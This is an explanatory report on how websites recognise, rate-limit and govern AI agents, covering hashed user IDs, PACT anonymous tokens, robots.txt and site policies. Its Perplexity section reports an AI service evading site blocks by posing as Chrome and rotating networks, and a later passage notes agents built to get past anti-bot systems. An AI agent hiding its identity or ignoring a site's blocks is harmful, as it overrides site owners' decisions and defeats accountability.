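In November 2026, Cloudflare addressed the problem of one bad user among many who share an agent. Suppose 5,000 of a shop's customers use the same hosted agent, which sends all their requests through one operator, and one of them uses it to try out stolen gift-card codes. If the shop blocks the operator, it also blocks the agent for the other 4,999 customers.

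For now, Cloudflare uses hashed user IDs to tell an agent's users apart. When a user logs in to a site, Cloudflare computes a code from her username or other main credential. The same user has a different code on each site, according to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*. A site can block one user's code without blocking the agent's other users. The feature is optional and in early access for large customers of Cloudflare's bot-management service.

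AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare announcement, describes site login records that show whether an agent submitted a login and, if so, which agent. An analyst can see which agents have used an account before and notice an unfamiliar one. If an attacker is using an agent in someone's account, the analyst can block that account's code.

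The code identifies an account, so a shopper who checks out as a guest has no code, and an abuser can get a new one by opening another account. Blocking the code also stops the user when she visits the site herself, unless the site applies the block only to agents. If a thief has taken over the account, the block locks out the victim too. The code helps with accountability, but it doesn't show whether the user sent the agent or what she allowed it to do.

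### The Trusted Agent Delegation coalition

Cloudflare bases its longer-term plan on what it calls the Intermediation Principle, Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Under this principle, an intermediary should not change the business relationship between users and sites, or anyone's security responsibilities. Sites should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent as if she had come directly. The operator should also be accountable, because agents can do things no person could, such as working around the clock and in parallel.

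Cloudflare's paper sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to the IETF. The paper deals mainly with hosted agents and treats local ones separately. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members. The membership matters because Meta and OpenAI send most agent traffic, so a standard that neither adopted would cover little of it. The coalition also has plenty of competition, since by July Sweeney had counted several dozen individual drafts on some part of agent identity or delegation.

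The principle is reasonable for a customer with an account, who would have logged in anyway, but it supports much less disclosure from someone who is only browsing. A person can compare shoes at ten shops without giving any of them her name, and by the same principle her agent should be able to do the same. Cloudflare could fairly reply that even an anonymous visitor reveals an IP address, a device and perhaps old cookies, and that a hosted agent replaces these with its own. But a site that asked for her account instead would learn more about her than those details would have revealed.

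### The privacy cost

Sites can reduce the burden of identification by asking for no more than an action needs. *AAuth* (2026), another draft intended for the IETF, defines three levels that a site can require, which describe the agent rather than its user. At the lowest level, a signature shows only that the same agent has returned. At the middle level, the site can verify the agent's identity, and at the highest, the agent must have a token that authorizes its access. When a site refuses a request, it tells the agent which level it requires. A shop could leave its product pages open to everyone, ask for the lowest level from agents that send many requests, and require authorization only at checkout.

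Hashed user IDs reduce privacy only slightly for someone who has logged in, because the site already knows her account. Each site gets a different code, so sites can't use the codes to match their customers. But the code is a pseudonym, and Cloudflare lets site owners group a user's IP addresses, locations and devices under it. The separate codes also don't protect the user from Cloudflare itself, whose servers read the login details to compute them. She must trust the company not to combine what it sees on different sites.

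Delegation also creates records of the user's activity. An authorization service that issues tokens for many shops can learn where the user's agent goes. Ganesan's authenticator keeps a signed record of each action it approves or refuses. This record would be useful if an order were disputed, but it would also be a detailed history of what the user buys. Chan and colleagues suggest showing each party only the attributes it needs, but warn that whoever receives a user's identity may pass it on, deliberately or not.

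For a purchase on account, the shop needs some information about the user, since it has to know whom to charge and where to send the order. Sites that only want to control abuse need less. Google's reCAPTCHA slides from the July 2025 IETF meeting call for a way to track the reputation of each party behind an agent, so that a few bad users don't spoil access for everyone, but they explicitly don't ask for an authoritative user identity.

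## Can a visitor be vouched for without being identified?

To stop one visitor from requesting 50,000 product pages, an online shop has to count that visitor's requests. Counting by IP address penalizes everyone who shares the address, and counting by account forces people to log in before they can browse. A third option is an anonymous token, which shows cryptographically that a party the shop trusts has vouched for the visitor, without revealing who the visitor is. If each visitor can get only a few tokens, the shop can limit each visitor's requests without identifying anyone.

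### How to sign a number without seeing it

The issuer, which hands out the tokens, usually knows its users, for instance because they pay for an account. If it used ordinary signatures, it could keep a copy of every token, later compare the copies with the tokens the shop received, and work out which user went there. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum solved this problem with the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a number it can't see.

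One version uses RSA, a common signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. Every result is reduced to its remainder after division by *n*, which is written "mod *n*". The issuer chooses *n*, *e* and *d* so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number.

1. The user's browser picks a random serial number *m* for the token and a random blinding factor *r*. It sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e* mod *n*.
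2. The issuer checks that the user deserves a token, raises the number it received to the power *d*, and returns the result. This equals *m*^*d* × *r* mod *n*, because the two powers cancel out for *r*.
3. The browser divides by *r*, which leaves *m*^*d* mod *n*. This is the issuer's signature on *m*.
4. Later, the browser shows a site the serial number and the signature. The site raises the signature to the power *e*, checks that the result is *m*, and checks that nobody has used *m* before.

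In a small example, *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, the serial number is 5 and the blinding factor is 2. The browser computes 5 × 2^3 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer sees only the 7 and returns 7^7 mod 33 = 28. The browser divides by 2 and gets 14. The site computes 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. This matches the serial number, so the token is valid.

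The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the site has seen 5 and 14. Pooling these numbers doesn't help them match the two pairs, because serial number 2 with blinding factor 26 would also have produced 7. So would every other serial number the scheme allows, each with its own blinding factor.

Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate *d* from those factors, so real schemes use an *n* with more than 600 digits. They also scramble the serial number before signing it. Otherwise, a user with signatures on 5 and 2 could multiply the signatures to get a valid one on 10, a token the issuer never granted.

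### From Privacy Pass to Web Environment Integrity

Researchers developed the Privacy Pass protocol in 2018 to spare users of the Tor network some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. Tor hides its users' IP addresses, and sites often distrust its traffic. A user who solved one CAPTCHA received several tokens and could use one instead of solving another CAPTCHA. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, lists several later uses, including private search on Kagi, a search engine. These uses work partly because a few parties agreed in advance who would issue tokens and who would accept them.

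A token is only as reliable as the reason for issuing it, and a solved CAPTCHA has become a poor reason. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021) proposed tokens that a service could use to limit access without tracking anyone. Apple's version, introduced in 2022, relies on device attestation, in which special hardware in the user's device proves that the device is genuine and runs approved software. The user then gets a limited batch of one-time tokens that sites can't link to each other.

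Mozilla credits Apple's tokens with protecting privacy and showing that rate limits work, but has two objections. Attestation requires the manufacturer to keep ultimate control of a device the user has bought. The tokens also protect privacy only if the party that vouches for the device and the party that issues the token don't share what they know with each other. Relying on this may be acceptable with a few chosen companies, but not in an open system where anyone could play either role.

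Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal went further. It would have let a site request a signed statement about the visitor's browser, operating system and device. According to Mozilla, users would have lost control to the attester, which would decide which systems to approve, and to the site, which would decide which software to admit. If sites had admitted only browsers on a list, launching a new browser would have been nearly impossible. Other browser makers and many developers also objected publicly. Their main objection was to the power that attesters and sites would gain over users' software, which better cryptography would not have reduced. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023.

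### How PACT would work

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are based on the idea that a site needs to know only whether a visitor is staying within a reasonable limit. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that this is enough because bots do harm by operating at scale. The limit has to be tied to something scarce, or an attacker could keep coming back as a new visitor. That could be a trusted device, but also a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing.

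Suppose the user shopping for shoes subscribes to a VPN, and the shop distrusts the VPN's shared addresses. Under Mozilla's design, her visit would go like this:

1. The VPN company acts as an anchor, a party that vouches for people it knows. It gives her browser a few endorsements, which are one-time tokens that it signs blindly.
2. When she first visits the shop, her browser spends an endorsement with the shop's moderator, the party that checks endorsements and sets limits. The shop can do this job itself or use a service that it shares with other sites.
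3. The moderator gives her browser a credential, which holds a hidden balance and works only with that moderator.
4. On each later check, the browser presents the credential. The moderator learns only whether the balance is high enough, then adjusts it and returns a new credential.

All of this would happen in the background. Any site that knows something scarce about its users could become an anchor, and each moderator would choose which anchors to trust.

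The shop must not learn which anchor vouched for her, because that would reveal where she has an account. Her browser therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that her endorsement matches one of the keys on the moderator's list of anchors and reveals nothing else. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the draft standard that grew out of PACT, notes that the proof cannot hide the anchor if the list has only one.

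When the anchor is hidden, the moderator can't tell a visitor with a ten-year-old bank account from one who solved a CAPTCHA, so it can't give the first more access. It therefore has to start every new credential with the balance that the weakest anchor on the list justifies, although it can raise that balance as the visitor behaves well.

Extra endorsements also multiply what an abuser can do. If a moderator typically takes 200 requests to notice abuse under one endorsement, an abuser with five endorsements can make 1,000. Moderators therefore want anchors that together cover most of their visitors but give each visitor few endorsements.

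PACT proves only that a visitor holds a credential whose balance meets the site's limit. A program that holds the credential passes just as easily, so PACT does not prove that "a human is in the loop", although Cloudflare's announcement describes it that way.

### Refunds and revocation

Once an issuer has handed out ordinary Privacy Pass tokens, it can't cancel one person's, because it can't tell which ones are theirs. It can cancel everyone's tokens or mark them in some way, but marking them weakens the privacy they were meant to provide.

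Anonymous credit tokens solve this by using up the whole credential each time the visitor presents it, so the visitor depends on the moderator for a replacement. The browser proves that the hidden balance *b* covers a charge *s*, and the moderator issues a new credential with balance *b* − *s* + *r*, where *r* is a refund. The moderator knows the charge and the refund but not the balance.

For example, the browser might hold 100 credits and the shop might charge 10 per request. If the request looks normal, the shop refunds 9, and the new balance is 99. If the visitor seems to be testing stolen cards, the shop refunds nothing, which cuts the visitor off without identifying them. They lose the other 90 credits too, because the old credential is spent and the browser has not received a new one.

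Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* gives two more advantages over older tokens. The first is that only one request at a time can use a credential, so a visitor can't send a hundred requests at once against the same balance. An agent that opens many pages together would have to request them one at a time or hold several credentials. The second is that the issuer can set different limits for different users or bots without making them recognisable. The slides report that Cloudflare and Google are exploring these tokens for limiting AI agents.

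Cutting off a credential stops an abuser only until they get another endorsement. The moderator keeps a list of spent endorsements, so the abuser can't reuse the old one.

### How an agent would get tokens

An agent could carry its user's credentials. The site would admit the agent based on the user's standing and reduce the user's balance if the agent misbehaved. Schlesinger and colleagues note that the site cannot tell from the credential whether a request came from the agent or the user. This is enough for a site that cares only about the volume of requests, but not for a shop that wants to know whether an agent placed an order. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants in a PACT workshop regarded AI agents in browsers as user agents (the web's term for software that acts for a person), and therefore as covered by the design's main purpose.

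Alternatively, an operator could run its own anchor. Meta, for instance, could give endorsements to each Muse user's agent. The shop could then cut off one abusive user's credential without blocking Muse for everyone else. Unlike Cloudflare's hashed user IDs, this would also work for guests who never log in. But the shop would have to trust Meta to limit how many endorsements each user gets.

Mozilla says this route lets sites choose how to treat agents without detecting them. But if a moderator put Meta on the same list as VPN companies and newspapers, the moderator couldn't tell Muse from a newspaper subscriber. To treat agents differently, the moderator would need a separate list and separate credentials for them, which Schlesinger and colleagues include as an option.

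Some bots don't act for a user. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) adapts the same design for them. A bot would register with an anchor that has a published policy, such as checking that the bot belongs to a registered company or charging $100. In the basic version, a site sees which anchor vouched for the bot but not which bot it is, whereas Web Bot Auth gives every operator a public identity.

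A site could therefore limit each bot's requests or admit only bots that meet some condition. It couldn't use the tokens to block one named bot or audit a particular bot's actions. Rescorla and Barnes intend this restriction because they want to make it hard for sites to discriminate against individual bots. They acknowledge that anonymity also makes some abuse harder to handle. For example, one bot can collect several credentials where registration is cheap.

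### What can still identify a visitor

The tokens don't hide the other information in a request, so the shop still sees an IP address, cookies and the details that make up a browser fingerprint. Schlesinger and colleagues treat these as problems each deployment must solve separately. Timing can also link tokens. If a browser pauses to fetch a new credential and presents one a moment later, the moderator can guess that the two are the same.

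A dishonest moderator could give one visitor a list of anchors or a key that nobody else receives, then recognise that visitor by it. To prevent this, browser makers would have to make sure everyone gets the same lists and keys. They could also make the browser hold back tokens until enough people have the same kind.

Anonymous tokens mainly protect people who are browsing. Once a user enters her name and address at checkout, the shop knows who she is. If she uses a hosted agent, its operator knows which sites it visits for her, even if the agent uses anonymous tokens.

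### Where PACT stands

PACT is still a design and was not yet running at the end of July 2026 (Manic, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, 2026). Trouton (2025), an engineer at Google, proposed it in December 2025 for discussion in a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for browsers. The workshop that Schlesinger describes, held at Cloudflare's London office in May 2026, produced a candidate architecture called MoLE. On June 22, Cloudflare announced that it and the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge would develop PACT and submit it for standardisation.

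Engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare submitted the first MoLE drafts to the IETF on July 6. These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which do not commit the IETF to anything. The IETF has created a mailing list for discussing MoLE, but explicitly not a working group. As of early December, no working group seems to have adopted the drafts, which expire on January 7, 2027.

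The design is still missing important parts. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier's *MoLE Protocols* (2026) leaves the cryptography for one of its two ways of hiding the anchor to a separate, unfinished document. It also leaves open how charges and refunds for anonymous credit tokens will fit in. Mozilla acknowledges that the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

### Personhood credentials, and lending one to an agent

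PACT limits visitors by whatever scarce thing they have. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a stricter approach, limiting them by person. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without showing which one. Each issuer, which might be a government or another trusted institution, tries to give each person only one. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms.

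A person's pseudonym at a given service stays the same, so a ban can last. A banned abuser can return under a new pseudonym only if another issuer gives them a second credential. But the service can also connect all of a person's visits to it, which PACT is designed to prevent.

*MoLE Protocols* would bring the two ideas closer together with a method for using an existing digital document, such as a digital driving licence, as an endorsement. The browser would prove that the holder has a valid document from an accepted issuer without revealing anything else in the document. The licensing authority wouldn't have to take part, but if it didn't, it couldn't control how many endorsements each person gets.

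Adler and colleagues list verified delegation to AI agents as one use of personhood credentials. An agent could show that it acts for a real person without naming her. Whether she should be allowed to lend her credential this way depends on what the site uses it for. If a shop uses credentials to limit each person to two pairs of a rare shoe, lending does no harm, because ten agents with her credential would all appear under her one pseudonym and get only two pairs between them. On a dating site, where members want to know that they are talking to a person, lending defeats the credential's purpose.

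A site can forbid users from lending their credentials to agents, but the proof looks the same whether the user or her agent presents it. The site could demand a new fingerprint check on the user's phone each time, but that would bring back the interruptions that people use agents to avoid. A delegated credential that marked its holder as an agent would be more useful, since a shop could accept it and a dating site could refuse it. People would have a reason to use it only if sites treated the agents that carried it reasonably well.

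### Tokens for sale

A user who can lend a token to her own agent can also sell it to a stranger. In what is called token farming, people could open accounts just to collect endorsements, or sell the ones they don't need, and brokers could resell them in bulk. How well a site could withstand this depends on the price of an endorsement and on how many requests a new credential allows before the moderator cuts it off. The table shows what a million abusive requests would cost at two invented prices. The lower price is within the range that human workers charge to solve a CAPTCHA.

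| Requests before cut-off | Endorsements needed | At 1 cent each | At $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 200 | 5,000 | $50 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |

A moderator can make attacks more expensive by cutting credentials off sooner, but this is also stricter on honest newcomers. Brokers will buy endorsements from the cheapest anchor on the moderator's list. The drafts allow an anchor to endorse anyone who solves a CAPTCHA, and a list that includes such an anchor protects a site little better than a CAPTCHA would. Anyone who stole an anchor's key could produce unlimited endorsements for free.

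The designers reply that anchors must limit how many endorsements each user gets, and that moderators can stop accepting an anchor's endorsements if they lead to abuse. A moderator can't see which anchor vouched for an abuser, so Mozilla suggests that each visitor's browser send an encrypted record of the anchor it used. Several servers would jointly add up the records, and the moderator would see a score for each anchor but not the individual records. The architecture draft's section on this feedback is still a one-line note.

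Even if the score worked, it would identify only the bad anchor, not the user who sold the tokens. By design, neither the anchor nor the moderator can link a redeemed endorsement to its recipient, so a seller loses only the endorsement. The main defence is therefore to limit how many endorsements each user gets, which will work only if new accounts with the anchor are hard to get.

### Back to device attestation?

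Tying tokens to hardware is the simplest way to make farming them expensive, because an attacker would have to buy phones instead of opening accounts. But it would bring back the dependence on manufacturers that Mozilla objected to in Apple's tokens and Web Environment Integrity.

Mozilla responds that PACT allows many kinds of anchor and lets sites choose among them. Mozilla also hopes that dynamic limits will make weaker anchors usable, since a mistaken endorsement does little harm if the moderator can withdraw access quickly. But the design doesn't prevent a moderator from accepting only anchors that rely on attested devices. Every credential starts at the level of the weakest anchor the moderator accepts, so a moderator could offer newcomers more generous limits by removing weak anchors from its list. If farming becomes common, many moderators will probably do this, even if none of them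 wants manufacturers to control access to the web.

### People nobody vouches for

Some people have no paid subscription, long-standing account or phone number of their own, and others use a browser that doesn't support the tokens. Mozilla replies that these people would be no worse off than they are today. They could solve a CAPTCHA or create an account to get a credential, then build up its balance through good behaviour, so they might face fewer CAPTCHAs than they do now.

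That reply holds only if sites keep treating visitors without tokens as they do today. Suppose that 50,000 of a site's million requests are abusive, and that 90% of the innocent requests start carrying tokens while none of the abusive ones do. That would leave 95,000 innocent and 50,000 abusive requests without tokens, so the abusive share of requests without tokens would rise from 5% to 34%. The site would have good reason to become stricter with everyone who lacks a token, even though their behavior hadn't changed. A missing Web Bot Auth signature has no such effect, because people's browsers don't sign requests anyway.

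As a partial remedy, *MoLE Protocols* proposes that browsers sometimes withhold a credential at random when a site doesn't strictly require one, so that sites have to keep working for visitors without credentials. If browsers withheld 5% of the tokens in this example, the abusive share of requests without a token would fall from 34% to 27%, which is still more than five times the share across the whole site.

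## What rules do websites set for agents, and do agents follow them?

A site can learn something about its visitors from signatures and tokens, but visitors also need to know what the site allows. Most sites still state their rules in robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages automated programs should not access.

### A request in a text file

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when crawlers were overloading small web servers. It remained an informal convention until 2022, when the IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309. The file has the same path on every site, `/robots.txt`. A shoe shop's might look like this:

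```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
Allow: /shoes/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler, and ChatGPT-User is the name OpenAI uses when it fetches a page for someone using ChatGPT. A crawler follows the group that names it, or the `*` group if none does. Within a group, the rule with the longest matching path wins, so ChatGPT-User may read `/shoes/trail-runner` but not the rest of the shop. Mistakes are easy to make. For example, if the owner had left out `Disallow: /` in the last group, ChatGPT-User could also have opened the checkout, because the `*` group doesn't apply to a crawler that has its own group.

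Under RFC 9309, a crawler may fetch anything on a site that has no robots.txt file, but it must treat the whole site as off limits if its request for the file returns a server error (a 5xx status code).

The protocol doesn't block crawlers that ignore the file, because the server sends the page to anyone who requests it. According to the standard, its rules "are not a form of access authorization". *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system has worked because the large search engines consistently followed it, which made the remaining rule-breakers tolerable. The system works much less well with scrapers, whose owners want as much data as they can get.

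Publishers turned to robots.txt when AI companies began collecting training data. *terms.txt* reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text restricted from AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5% in the training collections studied, and to more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Rules for user-triggered visits are rarer. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of robots.txt files only had rules that applied to all crawlers. Among the files that named specific crawlers, 7.5% mentioned ChatGPT-User. A site can't write a rule specifically for Muse if Muse identifies itself as Chrome.

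### Does a rule for crawlers apply to a user's agent?

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to visits that a user requests. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI services that look up pages to answer questions, quotes OpenAI's position that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit. Google and Perplexity say in their documentation that their user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, and Google includes Google-Agent among these fetchers. Anthropic promises that its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for user-requested visits.

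The case for exempting agents that act for a user from robots.txt is that people's browsers have never consulted it, and RFC 9309 describes its subject as "automatic clients known as crawlers". Calling every program that processes a page for someone a crawler also seems wrong, since that would include a blind person's screen reader.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* gives the opposing argument that the file arguably covers these services because they pass the page to software instead of the user. A screen reader gives the user the page itself, while an AI service may read twenty pages and give the user three sentences.

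One side looks at who started the visit, and the other at who receives the page. The first test works badly for standing instructions. If a user tells an agent to check forty shops every hour until a price drops, that one instruction causes 960 page loads a day, and the user sees almost none of those pages. This is close to what a crawler does, so the exemption is hard to defend for such monitoring, though it is reasonable for a single errand.

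### Newer ways to state a rule

Several newer formats concern what an AI company may do with a page after fetching it. The IETF's AI Preferences working group, formed in 2025, is drafting a common vocabulary so that a site can, for instance, permit search and refuse training. Cloudflare already adds a similar line to many customers' robots.txt files:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
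```

*Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) explains the last field, which Cloudflare began testing in July 2026. The value `immediate` lets a visitor interact with the site but store nothing, `reference` also permits indexing and short excerpts with a link, and `full` permits summaries and reproduction. An agent buying shoes should need only `immediate`. The line states a preference and doesn't block anyone, but Cloudflare plans to withdraw its Verified label from bots that it catches abusing the signals. Those bots could then lose access to many of the sites behind Cloudflare's network, which handles more than 20% of web domains.

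*ai.txt* (2025) proposes more detailed rules, under which a site could let AI systems index a page but not summarise it. Marro and colleagues point out that such a format still can't restrict what an agent clicks. They propose a separate file, `agent-permissions.json`, for that purpose. In their format, a shop could require confirmation before an agent presses the "buy" button:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
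  "selector": "#buy",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

The `selector` identifies the button in the page's code. Other rules can limit how often an agent acts, for example to ten posts an hour. Rules can also give instructions in ordinary language, such as adding "_bot" to the username of any account the agent creates. The file can also point agents to a programming interface that does the same job as the page.

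Marro and colleagues expect shops, booking services and research archives to want such a file, but not sites that depend on advertising. The file's precision may be a weakness in practice. A redesign that renames the button would silently disable the rule, and an agent that works from screenshots would need extra software to identify the element it is about to click.

A site's terms of service are the rules most likely to mention automated visitors. Amazon, for example, told Meta that Muse's continued access violated Amazon's site policies. An AI model can read such terms, but an agent's software doesn't normally look for them before it acts. Whether the terms are legally binding is a separate question. In July 2025, Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, added a plain-English comment to its shops' robots.txt files that prohibited "buy-for-me" agents from completing a payment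 without a final review. Crawlers skip comments, so only a person or a language model would have understood it.

### Do automated visitors comply?

The most useful experiment is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), in which researchers changed the robots.txt file on a university's websites and watched how bots responded. In one version they asked all bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, in another they limited most bots to certain pages, and in the strictest they barred most bots from everything. AI search crawlers complied with the delay 90% of the time, with the page limits 67% of the time and with the ban 35% of the time.

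The 90% figure overstates compliance, because a bot that fetches one page and leaves counts as obeying the 30-second delay even if it never read the file that sets it. The researchers therefore measured how often bots kept to that pace before the rule existed. The low figure for the ban is more informative, because a crawler that obeys a ban has to go without the page, not just wait for it.

An earlier study, cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions*, found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did follow robots.txt. The two results are compatible if the best-known companies' collecting crawlers follow it more often than AI search crawlers as a group. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found in November 2026 that OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers, which act for users, did not follow robots.txt. This matches OpenAI's stated policy, while xAI's documentation doesn't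 cover the question.

All these studies concern programs that fetch pages. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of agents that operate a browser. The closest substitute is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which draws on public documentation and correspondence with developers. It found that few agents made themselves recognisable and that some products are designed to get past anti-bot systems. This is evidence about disclosure and design, and it doesn't show how often any agent breaks a site's rules. However, a developer who advertises that an agent can get around bot detection probably hasn't programmed it to check robots.txt.

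### Cloudflare's charge against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare made the best-known accusation of rule-breaking when it reported that Perplexity was crawling covertly. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and given them robots.txt files that barred all bots. It then asked Perplexity's search service about the domains and received details of their content.

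Cloudflare also reported that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests for the same pages arrived from a visitor that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac, used addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switched networks when blocked. Cloudflare attributed three to six million such requests a day to Perplexity, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawlers, and removed the company from its list of verified bots. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped, although OpenAI's fetcher evidently no longer does so.

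Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches a page because a user has asked a question, doesn't keep the page for training, and should count as the user's agent instead of a crawler. It also accused Cloudflare of misattributing traffic from Browserbase, a remote-browser company, and said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

The test on the new domains is good evidence that Perplexity, or a supplier working for it, read pages that robots.txt disallowed. Cloudflare's daily totals are weaker evidence because they depend on its own method of recognising disguised traffic, which outsiders can't check.

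Perplexity's main argument, if right, would justify ignoring robots.txt under its own name, but not posing as Chrome after a site has blocked that name. At that point the site has blocked Perplexity as well as stating a rule, and Perplexity gets past the block only by hiding who is visiting. Perplexity is also responsible for any of those visits that Browserbase's browsers made on its behalf.

### Between allowing and blocking

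Since July 2026, all Cloudflare customers have been able to set separate rules for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. They can allow each class, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages that display ads (Cloudflare, 2026). The "Agent" class includes both chat fetchers and agents that drive a browser. According to AiSeek, Cloudflare added the same three choices for individual personal agents in November.

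Default settings matter more than the available options because many site owners never change them. By default, new domains that have joined Cloudflare since September 15, 2026 block agents and training crawlers on pages with ads but admit search crawlers. Cloudflare's stated reason is that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. That is a reasonable guess for a news article, but the default also blocks agents from a shop page with a single banner ad, even if the shop would welcome the order. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) reports that 17% of site owners restrict training and almost none block search, and that only 23% of merchants can see the traffic and sales that come from AI-assisted shopping. Most merchants therefore cannot easily judge what blocking agents costs them.

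A site can also set finer rules for particular pages and actions:

- It can limit the rate of requests. A server can refuse a request and send a `Retry-After` header, which gives the time to wait. The limit has to fit the number of users behind the visitor. If 250 of Muse's users are browsing a shop at once and the shop allows Meta 60 requests a minute, each user's agent gets a page about every four minutes.
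- It can offer read-only access, so that an agent may search and compare but not post, buy or change an account.
- It can keep certain pages for people, such as a support forum or a dating profile.
- It can require a person's confirmation for risky steps. A travel site might let an agent check seats but ask the user to approve the booking. The site can't verify a confirmation that the agent merely reports, so for expensive purchases it should contact the user itself, for instance with a code sent to her phone.
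- It can charge for access.
- It can build a separate interface for agents.

Websites can charge agents for access using the HTTP code 402, "Payment Required". The designers of HTTP reserved the code in 1992, but it went unused for three decades while advertising and subscriptions paid for the web. In a newer protocol called x402, a site answers a request with this code, a price and the payment methods it accepts. The agent can pay and repeat the request with proof of payment, or go elsewhere. Cloudflare first applied the code to crawlers in 2025. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that the company's newer system extends paid access to any caller and any resource. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes a related tool that lets a site choose which visitors, human or automated, to charge for pages, datasets and APIs.

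Suppose a review site earns $10 in advertising per thousand page views, or one cent a page. At that rate, an agent that read thirty such reviews before buying shoes would owe 30 cents, a small addition to a $112 purchase. Spending 30 cents to answer an idle question would be harder to justify. The agent also has to pay for a page before it knows whether the page is useful, so its user would want to set a budget for reading as well as for the purchase.

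With a separate interface, agents don't have to operate pages designed for people. A site can send the text of a page without its layout, or list actions that an agent can call directly, such as "search by size". Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* notes that bots create unnecessary work for themselves and for sites by fetching pages that haven't changed since the last visit. The site also gains control, because it decides which actions to offer. But it has to keep two versions of its shop consistent, and an agent that finds the interface too limited may go back to the ordinary pages.

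### What businesses chose in autumn 2026

Muse's launch in September forced many companies to choose a policy quickly. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report in The Verge on how they responded:

| Business | Policy toward agents | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse; users report that Grok, Instinct and OpenAI's Dots also fail | Access violates site policies |
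| Yelp | Admits agents that pay | They must join its data licensing programme |
| Delta Air Lines | Prevents agents from booking tickets | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Block agents from customers' accounts | Security |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | Let Muse shop | Partnership with Meta |
| Shopify | Has opened its network of shops to agents | None reported |

These policies seem to reflect each company's business interests. Banks may have to cover the losses when someone empties a customer's account. Yelp sells the reviews that an agent would otherwise read for free. Walmart can win orders from customers whose agents can't use Amazon. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, suggests that some blocks may be a bargaining position, and that Yelp's rule is in effect an offer to sell access. He also reports Meta's response that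 a site that blocks a personal agent is turning away the customer who uses it.

Websites sometimes block agents by accident. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes human-verification prompts that stopped agents even on the site of Walmart, a Meta partner. Walmart's policy was to admit Meta's Muse, but its bot detection did not yet reflect this. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, which should make accidental blocks rarer.

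### Does an agent inherit its user's access?

These companies disagree partly because they start from different ideas of what an agent is. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes the "agent-as-human-proxy principle", which holds that an agent acting for a person should have the same access and obligations as that person. Under this principle, a site could limit an agent's rate of requests but shouldn't block agents as a class.

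Under Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle, users and sites instead keep the obligations they had to each other before an agent came between them. Under either principle, a newspaper subscriber's agent could read the articles she has paid for, and a customer banned for fraud couldn't use an agent to return.

The two principles differ on whether a bank may block agents. Under the first, a customer's agent may move her money because she may move it herself. But in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) object to treating agents simply as users. They compare agents to brokers and other human representatives, who may lack information and unintentionally act against their clients' interests. A bank has a duty to protect the account from such mistakes and from attackers who hijack the agent. Cloudflare's principle preserves that duty, so it can justify extra checks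 on agents, or a block until those checks exist.

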